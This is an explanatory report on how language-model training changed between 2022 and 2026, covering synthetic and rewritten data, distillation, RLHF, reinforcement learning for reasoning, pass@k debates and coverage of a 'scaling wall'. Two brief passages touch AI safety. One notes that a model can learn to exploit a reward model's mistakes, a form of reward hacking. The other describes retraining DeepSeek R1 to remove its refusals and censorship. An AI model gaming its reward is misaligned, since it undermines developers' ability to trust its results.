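The largest use of AI-written text in training is rewriting web pages. A model receives a real page and turns it into clearer prose, a tutorial or a set of questions and answers. The facts come from the page, unlike in text that a model writes without a source. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters. Its developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token mix, and about 6.5 trillion of those synthetic tokens were rewritten web text. The final model trained on 17 trillion tokens from the mix.

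Developers also generate problems and solutions, as Microsoft did early on for its Phi models. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), phi-1.5 trained on about 27 billion tokens, all synthetic except for 6 billion tokens of filtered code. The model came out in the same year as the first warning about collapse. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic data, totaling about 400 billion tokens, which its successor Phi-4 trained on repeatedly.

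Most of that data started from human material. In one method, a model took a piece of real code and wrote an instruction that could have led to it. The developers then had a model write code from the instruction and kept the example only if the new code closely matched the original. Synthetic solutions also suit next-token prediction because they can put the reasoning steps in order before the answer. A person may write the answer to a mathematics problem first and the working afterwards, so the model has to predict the answer before any reasoning appears.

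Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The "student" can learn from the text the "teacher" writes or, if the developer has access to them, from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. Distillation is at the centre of a dispute between American and Chinese developers, but it is also routine. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, mentions new synthetic data from stronger open models. The K2 Team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write tasks and to attempt them.

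In the collapse experiments, each model learned from a predecessor no better than itself. A stronger teacher can give the student knowledge that it lacks. That might suggest the student can never overtake the teacher, but Phi-4 did so on some tests. It has only 14 billion parameters and its main teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
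| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 also did well on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft finished collecting its training data, so memorised answers can't explain the result. Its weakness on facts is partly due to its size, since Qwen 2.5, another model with 14 billion parameters, scored only 5.4 on SimpleQA. But practice at reasoning also doesn't teach a model facts missing from its training text.

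### What a check adds

A model can surpass the model that generated its training data when something other than the generating model decides which outputs to keep. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 20% of the time. If it trains on all its own attempts, 80% of the examples are wrong, and on average they teach it to do what it already does. If a program runs each attempt and keeps only those that pass a reliable test, every remaining example is correct. The model could already write correct solutions, but it couldn't reliably identify them. Running the code supplies log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3, bits of information for each attempt that passes.

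The benefit depends on the test. If it also lets through 10% of the wrong attempts, the share of correct examples among those that pass is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

That is still far better than 20%, but the remaining errors are the ones the test can't detect, and training will reinforce them.

Microsoft ran and tested the synthetic code for Phi-4. Many questions from the web had no reliable answer, so a model answered each one several times and the most common answer counted as correct. The developers dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers were entirely inconsistent. Voting is a weaker check than running code because it uses no outside information. As with the low-temperature chess models, it works only if the mistakes differ from one another.

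Developers don't check all of their data. *K2-Horizon* lists "no verification in many pipelines" among its data principles, along with variety and the use of real material. The team's synthetic office tasks, for example, drew on 1.3 million real documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

### How much synthetic text helps

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, is one of two large controlled comparisons of synthetic and ordinary text. The team trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on ordinary web text.

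Textbook-style material, which a model wrote from a topic or outline rather than from a full page, gave worse results. Training on it alone led to clearly higher loss on ordinary text. When it made up one third of the training data, a billion-parameter model overtook the web-only version after about 20 billion tokens, but at two thirds the model stayed behind. Kang and colleagues consider the textbook results consistent with warnings about collapse and the results for rewritten pages inconsistent with them. They used unfiltered web text for comparison, so ordinary filtering might also have achieved some of the gain from rewriting.

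Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered web collection called DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. DCLM scored 13.77. The other rows show the results for pages that a small model had rewritten in four formats:

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
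|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat DCLM, but only the mathematics problems beat it without any web text. The rewriting model had one billion parameters, and using one with 27 billion brought no consistent improvement. The small model's text also helped to train a larger model, with 6.2 billion parameters. These results are hard to explain by knowledge from a strong teacher model, and are consistent with most of the information coming from the original pages.

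Rewriting can also make low-quality pages useful, which matters if good text is scarce. Models trained only on high-quality pages scored 11.82, and replacing half of that text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 12.99.

The studies disagree about how much synthetic text is best. Kang and colleagues found an optimum of about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found one of 60 to 80%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), whose synthetic text did not come from a stronger teacher, reports an optimum of about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used tests, some of which resemble the rewritten formats. All these models are far smaller than frontier models. Kang and colleagues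 also tested only one generation, so their results can't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

### From experiment to forecast

In the public version of the claim, the web would fill up with AI output, new models would have to train on it, and they would get worse as a result. Scientific American had already warned in 2023 that AI-written text "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model, as Schaeffer and colleagues recount. When the Nature paper came out, Gizmodo reported that models could turn original content into "irredeemable gibberish over just a few generations". Nature's own news article was headlined "AI models fed AI-generated data quickly spew nonsense", and the Wall Street Journal repeated a comparison of the process to inbreeding.

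These reports mostly left out the second version of the experiment, in which keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage. They also gave little weight to the word "indiscriminate", which Shumailov and colleagues used in their summary and Shumailov repeated to Gizmodo. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* was more careful, saying that the results could be disastrous if the practice continued unchecked, but that the tools would not simply stop working.

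The paper itself encouraged the broader reading. It called the process inevitable and said that its diagram, in which model output gradually takes over the training data, depicted what happens in real life with the internet. It also said that training new models might become "increasingly difficult" without text from before the mass adoption of language models, or access to large amounts of human data.

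So far the forecast has been wrong. Models have become much stronger since 2023, and developers, including Anthropic, now deliberately add synthetic text to their training data, in some cases trillions of tokens of it. This progress is weaker evidence that AI-written text collected from the web by accident is harmless, because developers filter what they collect and can still use older copies of the web. Nobody has published a comparison of two frontier models trained with and without such text, so it may have done harm that other improvements have hidden.

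### Variety, errors and the state of the web

Schaeffer and colleagues reject the idea of a catastrophe but expect some rare material to disappear, though they can't say how much or how fast. The loss would most affect small groups and unusual subjects, which an average score barely reflects.

Niklaus and colleagues measured one form of lost variety by asking several models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word, "Problem:". Only 68% of outputs in a smaller sample from SmolLM2, a small Hugging Face model, contained a complete solution. SmolLM2's text was still better for training, which the researchers attribute to its greater variety. Synthetic text also left gaps that web text filled. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained with synthetic text in the table format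 scored 7.66, against 9.25 for those trained on DCLM, a web dataset.

Errors in one source can spread to many training examples. Abdin and colleagues found that minor mistakes in the human text they started from could severely damage the synthetic documents made from it, and that questions written by people were much more useful than synthetic ones.

The web is harder to manage than a company's own synthetic data because no one can reliably track which pages a model wrote. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's models were producing about 100 billion words a day. Much of this presumably stays in private chats, and people choose what to publish from the rest. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that this selection makes the real cycle quite different from the closed loop in the experiments. Selection may remove some nonsense, but people don't necessarily choose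 what is accurate or unusual.

Shumailov and colleagues thought the companies that collected text early would have a lasting advantage. Public archives such as Common Crawl reduce that advantage, since anyone can download pages from before ChatGPT. But those pages contain nothing about later events, and a developer who wants human writing about those events has to separate it from AI-written text.

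## 2022–2026: post-training, from finishing touch to source of new ability

The usual picture of post-training dates from 2022, when it was a small part of training and mostly changed how a model responded to users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's outputs, then trained GPT-3 on the answers and used the rankings for RLHF. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the raters chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time.

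InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3, and its feedback data was tiny compared with the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for the worked examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. It was natural to conclude that GPT-3 already had the abilities and that the contractors had only taught it how to respond to users. Some test results supported this, as scores for reading comprehension and translation from French fell after RLHF, and OpenAI had to mix pretraining text back in to limit the drop.

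The headline result also measured preference rather than ability. A small model that answers a question will please a rater more than a large one that continues it with three more questions. But InstructGPT's improvements went beyond politeness. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its post-training data.

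### The removable filter

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use. *EvoLM* (2025) cites later work that challenges this hypothesis, which found that performance kept improving with more worked examples in post-training, much as it does with more text in pretraining.

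Post-training changes the model itself, but it is popularly described as a filter between the model and the user. A meme that spread from late 2022 drew the base model as a tentacled monster and RLHF as a smiley mask. Some technical writing gives a similar impression. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calls InstructGPT's reward model a "censor" model that guides text generation. The paper correctly adds that OpenAI used it to train the language model further, but "censor" suggests something that blocks a finished model's bad answers, whereas the reward model was used only during training.

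Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set. Each adjustment makes some tokens more likely in some contexts, and no separate block of weights holds the behavior it teaches. A company can also add filters outside the model, such as a second program that reads each request and answer and blocks some of them. Switching off that program doesn't change the model. Undoing post-training requires either a copy of the earlier weights or changes to the current ones, usually through more training.

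R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was restricted both by its training and by separate software on DeepSeek's website. When users of the website asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the model sometimes began an answer, which the software then replaced with a message that the question was out of scope. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model without the website. Many people assumed that this would remove the censorship. When Wired reporters tried it, answers no longer vanished, but the model still refused some political questions and answered others with the Chinese government's position. Some of that slant may come from pretraining on censored Chinese web pages, so the refusals are better evidence about post-training than the slant is.

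The search company Perplexity then trained much of this behaviour away. It collected about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that it considered censored, trained R1 to answer them factually, and released the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. The company reported that scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. People who believe in a removable filter are right that anyone who has the weights can often remove refusals quite cheaply. But Perplexity removed them by further training, and it had good reason to keep the rest of the post-training, which had taught R1 to reason at length.

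### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI had announced this kind of training four months before R1 came out. Its o1 model, released as a preview in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Barber and Denain say the current wave of reinforcement learning for ability began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved about 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the method in any detail.

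Alongside R1, DeepSeek described an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained from its V3 base model without worked examples. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, checking mathematics against known solutions and code by running tests. DeepSeek used no reward model for this, because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes over a long training run. It updated the weights using the group comparison described earlier.

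DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning to learn from. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question. Part of the rise may come from better formatting, since base models often fail to state an answer clearly.

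R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with several thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them selected from the model's own output, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also covered human preferences. These steps match what most people mean by post-training. They made R1 a usable product and raised the exam score to 79.8%, only about 9 points above R1-Zero's.

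General measures of AI ability also began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. Epoch places the change in April 2024, months before o1, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Epoch also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, which fits the timing of o1 better. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 150 studies and system reports, calls post-training "a primary driver" of recent progress in reasoning models.

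### The market for tasks

This training needs many tasks, and an industry now produces them. Many training environments are copies of commercial software. In a copy of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and in a copy of Excel it might have to build a table of revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a known answer. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while in programming each task often has its own environment.

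Barber and Denain found that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending in a year would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of it went on environments. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other laboratories.

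The sellers include specialised start-ups and firms such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret. The work still depends on people, who now spend more time writing problems and graders than writing model answers. Several interviewees found quality control harder than recruiting experts. One complained that many copied websites are too buggy to use for training. A poor task wastes the money spent on training as well as its own price. One company estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on.

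Office work was the area interviewees most expected to grow. One thought mathematics might be shrinking as a share of the market, and another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but what a model learns from them carries over less well to other abilities. Developers' purchases suggest they don't count on practice in one subject to improve a model in all the others.

### GPT-4o and o3

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that help to separate what pretraining contributes from what comes after it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The data cover 13 base models, all tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,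 answered for Anthropic in December. A Japanese summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets the losses beside scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch's and added many benchmarks of its own, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, according to the notes page *Epoch AI*. Epoch's scores still give a rough idea of the scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. That is a difference of 36 points, so a 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is very large.

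The base models behind GPT-4o and o3 predicted the test material about equally well. Better pretraining, as measured by loss, can't explain the gap, so most of it must come from later stages. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because o3 also had other post-training and uses far more computation per answer to reason at length first. Reinforcement learning trained o3 to use that extra computation well, so the gains from training and from longer reasoning are hard to separate.

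This is not a controlled experiment either. The loss describes one company's code, and two base models could match on that but differ elsewhere. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. The pattern does recur at Anthropic, however, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pretraining still counts, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points more, though it remained 12 points behind o3. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

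### Adding ability or bringing it out

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now reliably does what it could previously do only by luck. Researchers who understand the process equally well disagree about which is happening. *Continually self-improving AI* argues firmly that post-training can't bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining, and that pretraining therefore limits what the model can do. Pachocki leans the same way when he describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

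Tests of the question usually rely on a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

expected pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. Reinforcement learning raises the first to 80% but reduces the second to zero:

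| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The post-trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the test problems if it gets enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but in almost every comparison the base models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter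 base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A correct answer among hundreds of attempts might be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. Results were similar for code, which is even harder to get right by luck because a program has to pass every test. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them. By contrast, a Qwen model trained by distillation, on R1's written reasoning, beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the researchers think a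 stronger teacher can add reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning did not.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of action might change it. A team at NVIDIA soon replied with ProRL, published in May 2025, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model went through more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. However, the starting model had already been trained on R1's output, so it was not a plain base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the limit, for training that introduces tasks in a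 planned order.

### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

The matter is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what is in their pretraining data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead, where a program can judge every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from Lichess, then trained them on written-out lines of possible moves, which served as reasoning. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, giving a model a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

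Pretraining loss predicted the results after reinforcement learning very well, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in size. The researchers summarise the relationship as

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The first term is the expected score at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. The second adds g points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, until the test becomes too easy. The size of g depends mostly on how many tokens the model was pretrained on. Models with more pretraining therefore started higher and improved faster. The best share of the budget to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

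The researchers also analysed individual moves and found that, on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 improved throughout while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

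Shen and colleagues take the increase in moves that were once nearly absent as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing preferences. This is weaker evidence against Yue than it first appears, because a move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 64 attempts about 93% of the time. By the standard of pass@64, the model could already find it. The 5% threshold does not separate such moves from one-in-a-million moves, which the model would almost never find in 64 attempts. The models were also tiny and trained only on chess, although the team's 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same link between pretraining loss and later results.

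Other controlled studies found limits on what reinforcement learning can do with a weak base model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks and found that post-training brought real improvements only when pretraining had established the basic skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a short post-training stage could not teach missing retrieval and reasoning skills, and that further training worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. It recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining. These findings agree with the OctoThinker result, in which the same recipe worked on Qwen but failed on Llama.

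A program can learn Go by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random play, but almost everyone in the dispute accepts that a language model needs a good base first. They disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take the model beyond that base.

For many practical purposes the distinction matters less than it seems. Someone who gets 256 answers from a base model still has to recognise the right one, which is easy for code with tests and hard for most other work. Reliability matters even more on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about once in seven or eight. The second model can do a job that the first almost never finishes, without any new ability at any single step. On a strict definition the base model had the ability all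 along, but a forecaster who relied on that definition would have missed the change.

### How much a reward can teach

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this kind of training gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining does. In pretraining, the text reveals the correct token at every position. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that already predicts well has less to learn from each token, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

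In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model learns one fact at the end of each attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information, when the success rate is 50%. At 2%, near the lowest rate that environment builders want, it provides 0.14 bits. Ord estimates that models of o1's generation wrote at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Tasks that take a person an hour or two may need a million tokens, which raises the ratio to about 3 million. The ratio grows as developers train models on longer tasks.

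Ord checks the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, he gets 3 bits per token. This is generous, because Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter, at which the model could keep only about 0.36 bits per token. The correction shrinks the gap about eightfold but still leaves an enormous difference.

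Ord notes that the ratio compares upper limits. A model may fail to use much of the information that pretraining offers, and graders can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth much less than knowing whether a proof works. He grants that the argument may be much weaker than it first appears.

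Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning by arguing that it produces deep skill in narrow areas rather than broad ability. DeepMind's programs became superhuman at one Atari game or at Go, but learning one game usually interfered with learning the next. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. He expects fewer such surprises in future, with large gains in the subjects developers train on and smaller ones elsewhere. If so, a rising score on a mathematics benchmark is weaker evidence of general progress than it was in 2022.

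The dispute about base models suggests one reply to Ord. Selecting an approach that the model already tries once in a thousand attempts takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model learned in pretraining, a small amount of information can produce large gains. This is a defense of the results so far, but it makes Ord's point more serious for anyone who hopes to go far beyond the base model, because a skill built from nothing needs many more bits.

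Developers can also reuse solutions found through reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain report that laboratories turn successful attempts into worked examples for mid-training. A model trained on these examples gets a signal from every token, as in pretraining, and doesn't have to repeat the compute-intensive search that produced them.

Reinforcement learning's low information per token evidently hasn't prevented rapid gains. Benchmark scores rose in two large steps from GPT-4o to o1 to o3 while pretraining loss barely changed, and they also rose across the Claude Sonnet models. Some observers of OpenAI's later releases expect further reinforcement learning to make successive versions of one pretrained model considerably stronger. But many of these benchmarks cover subjects that developers target, so they hardly test Ord's claim about breadth. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't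 test it either, because mathematics has so many checkable tasks. Steady improvement in areas where developers have no graders and have bought no environments would be better evidence.

Leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree in public about what this means for safety rules. Pachocki wants developers to share their pretraining losses and agree on common limits, based partly on those losses, that they would not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the data but objects that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. According to oaoage, he also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and he describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

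## 2024–2026: reports that scaling had hit a wall

While reinforcement learning was making OpenAI's models much stronger, the press reported that making models larger no longer improved them as much as expected. On 9 November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Orion, the large model that OpenAI was preparing to follow GPT-4. OpenAI employees said that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some doubted that it was reliably better at coding. Two days later Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of their developers' hopes.

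These articles were about pretraining, or about particular unreleased models. The Information claimed in its headline only that the rate of improvement was slowing. Both it and Reuters described OpenAI's turn towards the kind of training used for o1, a model the company had previewed two months earlier. Much of the later coverage omitted this change in training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions headlines from that autumn that declared scaling dead. Sam Altman replied on X that "there is no wall", but he gave no figures, and OpenAI depended on investors who believed him.

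Sutskever gave his reasons in a talk on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He suggested that agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers might succeed pre-training. He also showed a chart of brain mass against body mass, in which human ancestors follow a steeper line than other mammals, to suggest that researchers could scale something other than what they had been scaling.

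Sutskever repeated the data wall argument, adding a forecast about methods but no date. People who quoted him as saying that pretraining was over left out the important qualifier "as we know it". Developers still pretrain every frontier model, but they now repeat, rewrite and select the text far more than they did in 2020, so his forecast has proved more accurate than the headlines about it.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

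OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not do especially well on benchmarks, since OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Many people thought the model confirmed the Orion reports. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster".

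GPT-4.5 was still clearly better than GPT-4o. It looked poor because o1 had already improved on GPT-4o by a larger margin, with a base model no better than GPT-4o's. The comparison showed that OpenAI had found something better to spend money on, but not whether the larger base model had brought as much improvement as it should have.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and the reaction was harsher because people had waited more than two years for a model with that name. In a New Yorker article that month, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this view, OpenAI could no longer get better models from pretraining and was using post-training to improve an existing one.

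The size of GPT-5's improvement depends on which model it is compared with. It scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, while the best model of two months earlier scored 147.5 and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126. OpenAI had already released most of the 24-point gain over GPT-4 in earlier models with other names, and regular users compared GPT-5 with the latest of those.

### Smaller gains from each tenfold increase

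Much of the coverage treated shrinking gains as a sign that the scaling laws had failed. Shrinking gains are what a scaling law predicts. One common form is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and α by fitting the curve to smaller training runs. The table uses invented values of E = 0.7, A = 1 and α = 0.1, and counts compute in multiples of the first run:

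| Compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Every row lies exactly on the curve. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the remaining loss above 0.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last. If the first run cost $1 million and price rose in proportion to compute, the fourth would cost $1 billion and the fifth $10 billion. A developer could reasonably decide that the fifth run is not worth the money even though the scaling law still holds exactly.

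The scaling law would fail if, for example, the largest run ended at a loss of 1.15 when extrapolation from the smaller runs had given 1.10. The Orion reports could not establish such a failure, because they were based on the opinions of people who had tried the model on tasks.

Small differences in loss can also matter more than they seem to. If loss falls by 0.10 per token over a 100-token passage, the model assigns that passage more than 20,000 times the probability it did before. In a summary, the machine learning company Weights & Biases writes that the GPT-4.5 team thinks of pretraining as compression, and adds that small reductions in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does.

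The scaling curve predicts a model's loss, but not which abilities it will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Orion could therefore have had exactly the loss that the scaling law predicted and still disappointed the people who hoped it would be better at coding.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

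*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, September 2025) estimates that OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole version number. GPT-5 broke this pattern, which made it an odd test of scaling. Epoch thinks GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, though the exact figures are uncertain.

The explanation starts from how little developers had been spending on post-training. Until 2024 most language models received about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance:

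| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Newer post-training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The sums are illustrative, and Epoch suggests in its notes that GPT-4.5 may have cost more than $200 million to train. It also calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

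The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI then put more money into post-training. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for tripling a $200 million pretraining budget, and Epoch thinks the gain from tripling post-training was at least as large. Any lab with a limited number of chips would have made the same choice, whether or not pretraining still worked.

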